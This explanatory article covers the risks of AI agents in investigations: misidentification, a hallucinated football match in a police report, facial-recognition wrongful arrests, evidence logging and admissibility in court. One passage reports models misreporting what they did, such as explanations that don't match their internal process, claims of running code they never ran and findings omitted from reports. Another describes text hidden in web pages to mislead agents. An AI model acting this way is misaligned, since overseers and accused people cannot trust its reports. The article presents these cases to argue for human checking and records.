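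The articles in the test concerned groups that analysts had already identified, so models did not have to work out who was responsible. The score called "attribution" measured whether a model cited its sources. In a separate task that was closer to real attribution, models had to match the behavior in an article to a standard catalogue of attack methods. Analysts use this catalogue to compare a new attack with earlier ones, so an agent that misses most of an attacker's methods has little basis for identifying the attacker. For the most precise model, o3-mini, 35% of the methods it listed were correct, and it found only 18% of those it should have found.

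Attackers can also imitate each other. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers later found that some of these traces were forgeries, and American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. An agent that looked only for similarities to known malware could easily have named the wrong country.

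### How agents pick the wrong person

**Shared names** are the most obvious source of mistakes, and false matches have already led to arrests. Part of the problem is how lookup tools present their results. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes tests in which a shop's AI agent looked up a customer and two customers matched. If the lookup returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that person's account and leaked their data. Many agents used the record they were given even when the result included a notice that there was a second match. Showing agents every match reduced these errors but revealed the other customer's street, even with some details hidden. A people-search tool that returns only its "best" match risks the same mistake.

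*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can choose the correct tool, use it on the wrong person and still pass a standard test that checks only which tool it chose.

The instructions given to a model matter too. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tested whether models could tell if two records described the same person or organization. Under one set of instructions, the model had to look for contradictions, such as different birth dates, and treat the records as a match if it found none. With these instructions, GPT-5 Nano, a small model, scored 0.95 out of 1 on F1, the combined measure of precision and recall. This rule can work well for detailed records, but it is dangerous for a common name on the open web, because a page that mentions only a John Smith in Chicago contradicts almost nothing about any other John Smith there. An agent should have positive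 evidence, such as the same employer in the same years, before it combines two records.

**Recycled usernames** are harder to spot because usernames are often good evidence. *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?* (2011) found that software could link accounts with high precision from the usernames alone, because people choose unusual names and reuse them or vary them slightly. This works for an unusual name like "velvetmarmot74" but not for a common one like "mike_s". Someone else can also take over an unusual name. *What's in a Name?* (2017) found popular, legitimate websites that still linked to Twitter names that other people had taken over. An agent that follows such a link will attribute the new owner's posts to the old one. It can avoid some of these mistakes by checking whether the account is older than the page that links to it.

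**Stale addresses** and other outdated records can lead an agent to a stranger even when it has identified the right subject, because someone else now lives at the old address and may have the old phone number. *mimeo* (2026), which describes software that compiles public material about experts, warns that a person's web record is "incomplete and dated." The software's worst identity failure involved the least visible person in its collection. Checking a second database may not help, because data brokers often copy from the same sources and can repeat the same old address. The agent should therefore report when an address was last confirmed as well as how many sources list it.

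**Planted profiles** are deliberate impersonations. A former partner can open an account in a woman's name, copy her photograph, employer and home town from her real page, and then post threats. An agent that compares these details will find that they all match. A forger cannot easily copy history, such as years of conversations with people who know her, or a link to the account from a page she controls. According to Palmieri and colleagues, a group of studies of automated OSINT collection included no tests on deliberately manipulated material.

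Subjects can also mislead an agent. *Profiling for Pennies* tested a defense in which people put text on their own pages to confuse an agent that reads it. A person with a stalker has good reason to do this, as does a fraudster who wants the agent to find someone else.

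## Checking a finding before anyone acts on it

An agent can identify the right subject and still report something false about them. Readers of the agent's own report know where the claim came from. Once somebody copies it into a police briefing or a client memo, the next reader assumes that the organization issuing the document has established the claim, and may act on it.

### A match that never took place

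Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, England, were due to host Maccabi Tel Aviv on November 6, 2025. West Midlands Police recommended barring all visiting fans, partly because of violence in Amsterdam when Maccabi played Ajax there a year earlier. On October 16 the city's safety advisory group, a panel that advises on large events, accepted the recommendation. After public criticism, the panel's chair asked the police to put their intelligence in writing so the panel could reconsider on October 24.

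According to the written report, Maccabi had last played in Britain on November 9, 2023, against West Ham United. That match never happened. Fixture lists show that West Ham played at home that evening against the Greek club Olympiacos, in a different competition.

In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), a letter by Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, one interviewee traces the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and calls it "an AI hallucination." A person ran the search and used the plausible sentence it returned, so this was not a case of Copilot running a long investigation by itself.

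Several people could have caught the mistake. The force's intelligence unit validates such material, but some of the report never went through the unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The most senior level of the force approved it anyway. MPs later heard that the force had not yet authorized its staff to use AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*.

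Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the same report, including these:

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river | One Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
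| Maccabi fans committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports recorded an assault on one driver |
| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

It isn't clear how many of these came from Copilot. Cooke tied only the invented match to it, but MPs saw confidential evidence that it had produced other key claims, as Harris reported in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (2026). The invented match didn't cause the original ban, since the police had not mentioned it in the briefings before October 16. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the habit of accepting whatever fits an existing view. The force expected trouble from Maccabi fans, so a report of trouble seemed to need no checking.

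The errors then spread. One officer told the inspectors that the force had based its main messages to the media on the report. According to Inside World Football's *West Midlands Police apologises for Aston Villa-Maccabi Tel Aviv debacle*, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that nobody had used AI and blamed "one individual doing one Google search," but admitted in January 2026 that the match came from Copilot. He left that month. Particle News reported in *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive* that the force had suspended its use of Copilot. In August the IOPC, which investigates complaints against the police, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member.

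### Jailed on a resemblance

Police in the United States have jailed innocent people after acting on unchecked results from facial recognition software, which compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and returns the most similar faces. An AI agent that proposes a name gives detectives the same kind of lead.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined 23 police departments with detailed enough records of how they used such matches. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the departments' own rules, which shows that a written rule to corroborate a match often fails. Few departments keep such records, so the sample is not random and can't show how common the practice is nationally.

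The Post found eight people who had been wrongly arrested, and concluded that basic checks would probably have cleared most of them. Detectives had not asked about alibis or compared tattoos. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another man. In Miami, facial recognition software correctly identified Jason Vernau in footage from a bank, but he was there to cash a legitimate check. Police had not compared the time of his transaction with the time of the fraud.

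By the spring of 2026, Yu and Wessler had counted 14 known wrongful arrests involving face recognition in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Their list omits Vernau, whom the software had identified correctly, and Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024. In November 2026 a federal judge let Vizcay Osorio sue the detective, holding that police may not arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Adding those two men and Jalil Richardson, whose case collapsed in May 2026, brings the total to at least 17. The real number is probably higher, since most states do not require police to disclose that they used the software.

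Richardson's case is the hardest to explain as laziness, because the police did look for corroboration. In April 2025, a man told the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, that a car he had bought in a supermarket parking lot was stolen. The software compared footage of the seller with its database and returned Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, as an "85% match." The buyer and his brother both picked Richardson out of a photo lineup, and a judge issued a warrant.

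Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and about 50 more in Jacksonville, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. His lawyer then produced timesheets showing that Richardson had been at work nearly 400 miles away when the seller handed over the car. By then, Richardson had lost his job and his home. The sheriff's office told Action News Jax that facial recognition was not the deciding factor and that both witnesses had spent about half an hour with the seller.

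That defense treats the lineups as separate evidence, but they depended on the software. It had searched for someone who looked like the seller, so the witnesses were likely to pick him whether or not he was guilty. The usual way to weigh such evidence is:

odds of guilt after a pick = odds before × (chance of a pick if guilty ÷ chance of a pick if innocent)

If witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, each pick multiplies the odds of guilt by six, and two picks raise a 50% chance of guilt to 97%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 50% of the time, each pick multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and two picks raise a 50% chance to 59%. The witnesses may be equally confident in both cases. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to lineups with an innocent lookalike. The timesheets were better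 evidence because they did not depend on what Richardson looked like.

### Why reviewers trust the machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. Training does not remove it. The Washington Post mentions a 2012 experiment on fingerprint examiners by Itiel Dror, a neuroscientist at University College London. His team changed where the true match appeared on 3,680 computer-generated lists of possible matches, then slipped the lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners, who made 55,200 comparisons. Examiners were more likely to declare a false match near the top of a list, even when the right print was further down. The position of the right print also affected how often they missed it.

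When an agent ranks its findings, the order and the agent's confidence labels can influence the reviewer's judgment. The operator can reduce this influence by shuffling the findings and hiding the labels until the reviewer has reached a view.

Telling reviewers to concentrate harder may not help much. In a 2020 experiment by John Howard and colleagues, 376 volunteers rated how similar pairs of faces were, some after seeing an earlier verdict of "same" or "different." Those who saw a verdict were still looking at the faces, since they told matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as the others did. But the verdict shifted their ratings toward it by a full step on the scale, whether they thought it came from a person or a computer. The size of the shift may differ among professional investigators, but the result suggests that reviewers should write down their own conclusion before they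 see the agent's.

### Why invented statements look true

A language model writes by predicting likely text, so a false sentence can look just like a true one. The police report's invented match involved West Ham, a real club that had won the competition a few months before the supposed date. That date was a Thursday, when the competition normally holds its matches. Nothing in the sentence looks wrong, so the only way to catch the error is to look up the match.

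Training and testing can also encourage guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know," a model always does at least as well by guessing, as Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *c* points. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains by answering only if:

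*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and declining to answer scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. A false accusation deserves at least that penalty, but a model that has learned to answer whenever it can will not apply such a strict threshold unless prompted to.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks them factual questions. It takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of responding that it didn't know. In November 2026 it reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

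The 59% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is the share of questions it answered wrongly instead of declining, out of those it didn't answer correctly. It is not the share of everything the model writes that is false. Imagine two models that each face 1,000 questions. The first answers 900 correctly and 59 wrongly, and declines the other 41. The second answers 400 correctly and 66 wrongly, and declines the other 534. The first model answers wrongly on 59% of the questions it doesn't get right, compared with 11% for the second, but only about 6% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 14% for the second.

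The test also requires models to answer from memory, whereas an investigating agent can search. It therefore does not measure how often an agent misreads a page, attaches a true fact to the wrong person or cites a source that does not support its claim. A low guessing rate is a good reason to prefer a model, but its findings still need checking.

### What a real check consists of

BBC Eye's reporters had far more material on Russian nationalist groups than they could read. Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system* describes Haystack, a set of agents that collected 10,000 social media posts from more than ten groups. The agents made 55,000 assessments of whether the posts included content such as nationalist ideology or raids on migrants.

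The team decided that a reporter should give the agents instructions at each stage, including which posts to assess, because this reduced guesswork. It had considered letting the agents collect, assess and analyze posts from a single instruction. The reporters also replaced the model's original labels for posts, "definitely," "probably," "probably not" and "definitely not," with "yes," "no" and "not sure." The new labels produced more precise leads, and "not sure" meant the model did not have to guess.

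Haystack produced hundreds of leads, and team members reviewed the evidence for them by hand. Such a check starts with opening the original source. A reporter who receives a "yes" for a raid should read the post itself, because the model wrote both the summary and the stated reasons. An operator who cannot find the source should not pass the finding on, a rule that would have stopped the West Ham match.

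The reviewer must then confirm that the source supports the exact claim. A post that calls for a raid does not show that one took place. BBC Eye's models also picked up euphemisms for migrant workers, such as "visiting specialist," and the team checked these terms with Russian experts. West Midlands Police reviewed the official Dutch reports about the supporter in the canal but wrote the opposite in their own report.

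A second source helps only if it does not depend on the first. Five channels that repost one video of a raid are one source. A witness who was there, or a court record, would be another. BBC Eye's investigation used Haystack, but it also drew on financial documents and more than a dozen interviews with migrants, current and former members of the largest group, and others. In Birmingham, the police made statements in a letter and repeated them in a later report, and a reader who saw both might have thought that each confirmed the other.

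Next, the reviewer should look for evidence that the finding is false. This means working out what else would be true if the agent were wrong, and where that would be recorded. If a nationalist group falsely claims to have raided a hostel, the hostel may have been closed that day. A suspect who was in another state will have left records there, such as the timesheets in Richardson's case. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited, even though she had social media posts from the time of the frauds tagged to Oklahoma. An agent can search for such evidence quickly, but it should do so in a separate run that does not start from the first run's conclusion.

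Finally, someone with no stake in the answer should decide whether to act, such as an editor who has not worked on the story or, at a small company, an outside lawyer. That person needs to see the sources as well as the agent's report, and must be free to decide against acting. In the West Midlands, the commanders who had recommended the ban also supplied the intelligence for reconsidering it, and Cooke thought the force should have challenged their recommendation more.

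BBC Eye's account of Haystack does not report how many "yes" labels the reviewers rejected or how many raids the models missed. The leads that reporters checked by hand are therefore more reliable than the counts. The team found that Russkaya Obshina, the largest group, appeared to have the biggest presence on the ground. If the models recognized its slang for a raid better than other groups' slang, they would have exaggerated the gap between it and the others. Reporters could test this by labeling a few hundred posts from each group themselves and comparing their labels with the models'.

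### When there is too much to check

Many people object that human review becomes a formality when an agent produces more than anyone can read. For example, checking all 55,000 of Haystack's assessments at one minute each would take about 917 hours, or 23 working weeks. A reviewer who has to finish in two weeks will skim the assessments or approve them all.

But the worst failures happened when there was little to check. West Midlands Police had one short claim to look up, and the detectives in the wrongful arrest cases usually had one suspect. They had time to check but believed they did not need to. A smaller workload helps only if the organization also requires proof that someone checked.

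Checking a random sample takes the least work. If 2% of the assessments are wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰), which is enough to warn the team of a problem. However, 2% of 55,000 assessments is 1,100 errors, and the sample would contain only about three of them. Sampling is therefore suitable for a statistic, such as the number of posts that mention raids, but not for an accusation against a named person. It also works better if the team samples "yes" and "no" answers separately, since a single sample can easily miss a rare but serious kind of error.

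A cap can limit an agent to passing on only as many findings as its reviewers can properly check. If one finding takes half an hour, a reviewer with six hours a day can check 12. The cap protects people from unchecked accusations, but the agent or its operator has to choose which 12 to send, and an important lead may be delayed or lost. In a missing-child case, that could be worse than a hurried check. Capping searches instead reduces the number of findings that need checking. Detroit's police ran 91% fewer facial recognition searches after the city tightened its rules, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Fewer searches put fewer people at risk of a false match, but the drop doesn't show that officers check the remaining matches more carefully.

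An operator can also test how well reviewers catch false findings. Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images to check whether screeners notice them, and an operator can similarly mix false findings about fictional people into the review queue. If a reviewer approves 15 out of 20, the review is a formality, regardless of what the policy requires. The operator must remove every planted finding before releasing the report.

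For the most serious decisions, a rule about evidence is better than any of these because it does not depend on how alert the reviewer is. Yu and Wessler report that a wrongful arrest settlement now bars Detroit police from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup, and that Indiana has a similar law. Under such a rule, Jacksonville detectives would have needed something else to connect Richardson to the car, and a call to his employer would have shown them where he was.

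## Recording what the agent saw and did

Jalil Richardson's lawyer could show where he had been because his employer kept timesheets. An accusation based on web pages can be harder to test. By the time a court or disciplinary panel considers an agent's findings, a post's author may have deleted it and the developer may have withdrawn the model. Anyone who wants to challenge or defend the findings then needs a record made during the run.

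### Preserving a web page

The best-known guide to this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) published with the University of California, Berkeley. It is written for investigators of war crimes and human rights abuses, but most of its advice suits any investigation.

Platforms or uploaders may delete a viral video within hours, so campaign groups and researchers archive copies at once, according to Erasmus School of Law's *From pixels to proof*. OHCHR advises investigators to save the best version they have of anything likely to disappear, then look for better versions. Graphic footage is among the material most likely to disappear, and it may be the best evidence of a crime.

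OHCHR's minimum record of a web page that may be used in court is its web address, its source code and an image of the full page with the date and time. It also recommends saving any photographs and videos as separate files, along with upload times, relevant comments, the collector's name, the IP address of the collector's computer and any false identity the collector used. The computer should set its clock from a reliable time server. The investigator then computes a hash of what they collected, so that anyone can later check whether the file has changed.

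The investigator then stores the original and works only on copies, recording every copy and every transfer. OHCHR repeats the usual advice to keep three copies on at least two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. Stored files can decay, so it also suggests periodically rechecking the hashes of a random sample.

The main technical standard for digital evidence is ISO/IEC 27037 (2012). It covers identifying, collecting, copying and preserving evidence, and was written largely for computers, phones and disks. Its custody record lists who had access to an item, when, where and why, and who was responsible for any unavoidable change. An annex to the European edition (ISO/IEC, 2016) sets out the minimum paperwork for handing evidence to someone else.

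The standard also calls for repeatability, meaning that an examiner who uses the same tools in the same way on the same item should get the same result. Copying a disk meets this test, since two examiners who do it properly will get identical hashes. An agent's investigation may not, because the agent may open different pages each time it runs.

### How an agent complicates the record

A page can change between the agent's visit and the reviewer's. Many sites also show visitors different content depending on their country or whether they have logged in. A link in the agent's report is therefore weak evidence of what the agent found there. The software should save a copy of the page each time the agent visits, without overwriting earlier copies.

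Even a perfect screenshot of a page may not match what the model received. Many agents give the model only the page's text, sometimes cut off at a fixed length, or a summary by another model. The model can receive a photograph's caption without the photograph. It can also receive text that the page's owner hid from human readers to confuse agents, which won't appear in the screenshot. The log needs to include the exact text sent to the model as well as the page.

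On a long run, an agent may also condense its earlier findings to make room for new ones. "Possibly the same John Smith" can become "John Smith" in the condensed version, and every later step then relies on that version. Keeping both the original and condensed findings lets a reviewer find where "possibly" was dropped.

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same instruction can lead to different searches. Switching the randomness off does not fully remove this variation. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one request to a model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly alters the rounding in the calculations. Small differences build up over an agent's many steps. If an agent makes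 20 choices and has a 95% chance of repeating each one, a second run has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of following the same path.

Often nobody can repeat the run, because the developer has retired the model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, but a murder case can take years. In 2025 the company also committed to preserving its public models after retirement, though a defendant would need its cooperation to use one. A police force that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can keep its own copy. Whatever the model, the log needs to record the exact version, because a name such as "latest" may refer to a different model a month later.

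### What to keep

A complete log holds the operator's full instruction, the model version and settings, and every search and page with its hash. It links each claim in the report to the items that support it and names the person who checked the claim. It also includes what the agent found but left out of the report.

OHCHR wants investigators to record their search terms and the route to each relevant item, but not every search result, which it considers too burdensome and of little value as evidence. That is reasonable for a person using a browser, but an agent's software can save the results automatically. The results also matter more for an agent, because nobody watched it choose which ones to use and which to ignore. An ignored result may help the accused. American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favors the defense, and they can't do so if the agent discarded it.

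The software around the model should write the log, and neither the model nor the operator should be able to edit it. Here is an invented entry from a search for a cello that someone stole from a Denver school on the evening of March 5, 2026:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 147, run 2 |
| Purpose and approval | Find who is selling the stolen cello; Lt. Ana Ruiz, March 9 |
| Instruction | "Find public listings for a cello with a repaired scroll. Do not log in or contact anyone." (full text and settings in entry 1) |
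| Model and software | Example-4, version 2026-01-15; search program 2.3.1 |
| Time | March 9, 2026, 21:32:07 UTC (15:32:07 in Denver) |
| Route | Third of ten results for "cello repaired scroll Denver" (entry 146) |
| Action | Opened marketplace item 88213 without logging in |
| Saved files | Page source, full-page image, two photographs, text sent to the model |
| Hashes, shortened | Source 9f2c…e41b; image c613…20fa; photographs 41d8…b7e5 and e09a…6c32; text 07ad…93c8 |
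| Hash of entry 146 | 5be0…1d7a |
| Claim supported | No. 12: "The account lowstrings listed the cello on March 5" |
| Found but left out | The account has sold 14 other instruments since 2023 |
| Reviewer | Det. Ruth Okafor opened the saved files on March 10 at 09:15, accepted claim 12 and added the earlier sales to the report |
| Later access | March 12, 10:40: Sgt. Paul Lindqvist copied the files for the prosecutor |

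A defense expert would probably start by recomputing the hashes. If they match, the files have not changed since someone computed the hashes. This does not show that the page was truthful, or that nobody altered both the file and its hash. Including the previous entry's hash makes such tampering harder. If H is the hash function, the hash of entry *n* is:

*h*ₙ = H(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Altering entry 146 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 147. A person who controls the entire log could still recompute every later hash. To guard against this, the police can send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service each evening, and the expert can compare it with the corresponding hash in the log.

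Next, the expert would look for missing entries. The entry numbers should run without gaps, and the number of calls to the model should match the developer's bill. If the bill shows 212 calls and the log shows only 180, the police have to explain the other 32. The marketplace's records should show a visit at 21:32:07 UTC. Denver's clocks had gone forward the day before, so a computer that missed the change could record the visit time wrong by an hour.

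The expert would then compare the page with claim 12. Suppose the page gives no date, only "Listed 4 days ago," from which the agent calculated March 5. If the site counts only complete 24-hour periods, the seller posted the listing by mid-afternoon on March 5, hours before the theft, so this is a different cello. Detective Okafor missed this problem, but the page source may contain the exact posting time. The 14 earlier sales also matter because they suggest a dealer, who might have bought a stolen cello in good faith.

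Finally, the expert could rerun the agent several times on the saved pages, if the model still exists. If only four runs in ten lead to lowstrings, the other six may point to sellers the police never considered. Defense lawyers who challenged Cybercheck had no comparable record. A log like this also makes it easier to show a court that a saved page is genuine.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

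Keeping a log takes storage and effort, but asking an agent afterward what it did is not a reliable substitute. The agent's explanation is new text and may not match what happened.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the process it used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced the calculations inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One part estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model's explanation was that it had carried the one, the method taught in school.

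Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit what decided the answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another Anthropic team put hints into multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An officer's instruction can also act as a hint. If it names a suspect, the agent may settle on that person and then present the match as the result of its searches, but the log would show that the name came from the officer.

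Models also report actions they never took. In 2025 the research lab Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. It often claimed to have run code anyway, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. An investigating agent might similarly report checking a court register it never opened. The "Ambiguity Check" in OpenOSINT's 2026 demonstration is a milder example.

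Omissions can be just as misleading. An agent's report may name nobody even when its searches had already turned up the name, as in Wen and Li's 2026 tests.

The 2025 experiments used models that are now old. Newer ones may describe themselves more accurately, but a lawyer would still need the log to check whether they had. The agent's written reasoning is worth keeping in the log because it can contain admissions. For example, if the agent wrote that a birth date did not match but was "probably a typo," the defense will want to know. Some developers provide only a summary of the reasoning, and a log that contains only a summary should be labeled that way.

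### Axon's Draft One

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that drafts police reports from the cameras' audio. It is not an agent, because the officer chooses the recordings and the program does not search for anything. But it has already forced police and legislators to decide whether to keep what an AI model wrote.

In July 2025, EFF, the digital rights group that counted the Flock searches, used police records and Axon's manuals to show that Draft One did not save its first draft or any later version. The officer edited the text, signed a statement that they had reviewed it and pasted it into the police report. The draft was lost when the window closed. If a report included the phrase "made a threatening gesture," nobody could tell afterwards whether the officer had seen the gesture or the program had inferred it from the audio. An officer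 whose testimony contradicted the report could blame the AI, and no record would show whether that was true.

Draft One's audit logs recorded little more than officers' requests for drafts, signing of statements and changes to settings. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with the program. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for that wording. Axon itself tracked which reports used the program, and exported the list for a Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

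Axon was open about the design. A product manager said at a public discussion that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to keep every draft. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) gives a better reason. In the version of Draft One for departments that use another firm's records system, the draft exists only in the browser so that no copies remain outside that system. Departments can have Draft One insert obvious errors that officers must remove, or require a minimum amount of editing.

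Stray copies of police reports are a risk, but a department can avoid them by keeping the first draft in its own records system. The comparison with a word processor is weaker. EFF replies that an officer's successive drafts have one author, while a Draft One report has two. The inserted errors encourage officers to read the draft, but a court can't use them to determine who wrote each sentence.

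A California law, SB 524, has applied to police reports written partly or wholly with AI since January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 10, 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Each report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm the facts. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which video or audio it drew on, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 524*. Only the signed report counts as the officer's statement, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters.

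When Newsom signed the bill, EFF pointed out that departments would need Axon to change Draft One, or would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using the program. Axon's May 2026 guide lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report," which suggests that the company has made the change. But officers can now type or dictate extra details before the program writes the draft, and Axon stores only the fact that they entered something, not what they entered. The California Legislature's analysis defines a first draft as one that AI alone produced, yet a false sentence in such a draft could still have come from details the officer added.

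A first draft would reveal even less about an investigating agent, because the agent's mistakes often begin with a search. SB 524 requires departments to keep the draft and identify the recordings it was based on, but does not clearly require them to keep the pages that an agent read and left out.

### Two investigations in Derbyshire

Police in Derbyshire, England, are investigating one of their own officers for allegedly perverting the course of justice by using AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases." Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported in June that the force had taken the officer off frontline duties but had made no arrests. *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence* (Beschizza, 2026) reported that prosecutors were contacting defense teams and courts about affected cases.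 TechRadar's *AI misuse in policing is a warning for any organization*, published on November 12, still described the misuse as alleged and gave no outcome.

The force has not disclosed what the material was. It could be a witness statement that AI tidied up from genuine notes, or one attributed to a witness who never spoke to the police. To tell these apart, investigators would want the original notes or recording, the officer's instructions to the AI, its output and every later edit. Those records would let prosecutors identify the affected cases and leave the others alone. Without them, defense lawyers have reason to question everything the officer produced.

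*Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records* describes a second Derbyshire investigation, into a different officer. The police watchdog, the IOPC, is examining whether a senior detective used Microsoft Copilot to make and justify decisions in criminal cases and entered sensitive case information into it. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported in October that the detective had received a gross misconduct notice but the IOPC had made no finding. The force had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as summarizing, on condition that officers entered no sensitive data.

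An approved program makes it easier to keep records. Thomas Drohan, who wrote the TechRadar article, notes that if an officer uses an unapproved one, the organization may have no record of what the officer asked or what the AI answered. Drohan's company sells investigation software and would benefit if police forces agreed with him. He is right about the missing records, though the Copilot case suggests that officers may misuse an approved program too.

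### Other people in the log

A complete log is also a large collection of information about people who have done nothing wrong. If an agent opens 400 pages that each mention 25 people besides the subject, the log holds 10,000 mentions of other people, even if the report names only five. A hacker or a curious officer could search it. Police could also reuse it for an unrelated case, which is the kind of scope creep the log should help to expose.

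OHCHR recognizes the conflict. It tells investigators to assess material before collecting it so that they do not gather too much, but it also warns that deleting part of a collection without recording what was deleted, by whom, when and why can cause serious problems in court. A person can look at a page and decide not to save it, but an agent's software has to save the page before anyone knows whether it matters, or the record of what the model read will be lost.

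When someone could go to prison, their need for the full log should come before bystanders' privacy. The agent already intruded on the bystanders when it read about them. Deleting those pages from the log would not undo that, and it could destroy evidence of a mistake. The argument for keeping the full log is much weaker for an employer checking a diploma, who has little reason to let an agent read 400 pages. Limiting the search protects bystanders better than searching broadly and logging less.

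The operator can also store the log in two parts. One part, for routine use by supervisors and auditors, lists the searches, times, versions and hashes. The other holds encrypted copies of the saved pages. Opening it requires a reason and a second person's approval, and the software records both. EU law already allows police to use the logs of who used their data systems only to check that the processing was lawful, to keep the data secure and for criminal proceedings, not to look for new suspects. A force could apply the same rule to an agent's saved pages.

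The saved pages and the list also need different expiry dates. If the investigation ends without action, the operator can delete the pages once the time for complaints has passed. If prosecutors charge someone, the operator should keep the pages until the last appeal is over. The operator can keep the list longer, and its hashes would still let an expert check whether a copy found elsewhere matches the page the agent saved. But the list is not anonymous. Web addresses and search terms often contain names, and hashing a short item such as a phone number hardly hides it, since a computer can quickly hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and find the match.

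## Getting an agent's findings admitted in court

A complete log lets people test an agent's finding, but a court must first agree to hear the finding. In an invented case, someone uses the account "coldharbor88" to threaten a port official in Duluth, Minnesota. A detective on a federal task force gives the account's posts to an agent, which reports, "The account belongs to Owen Tarrant." Tarrant repairs boats. The report cites two photographs of the same dog, a post about flooding on the day Tarrant's workshop flooded, and a fishing forum where a user also called coldharbor88 mentions the workshop. Prosecutors want a federal jury to hear the agent's conclusion.

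The Federal Rules of Evidence determine whether it may, and most states have modeled their own rules on them.

### Relevance and authentication

Relevance is the easiest test to pass. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less likely. But an agent's confidently worded findings can mislead a jury, and the judge may exclude them under Rule 403 if that risk substantially outweighs their value as evidence.

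Prosecutors must also authenticate the evidence. Rule 901 requires enough proof for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what they say it is. They can sometimes use a written certificate from a qualified person instead of calling a witness. Rule 902(13) allows one for a record produced by an electronic process, such as a web capture, and Rule 902(14) allows one for a copy of a file, usually verified by matching hashes. Such certificates can establish that a page contained certain words or that a report came from a certain program, but they don't connect Tarrant to the account.

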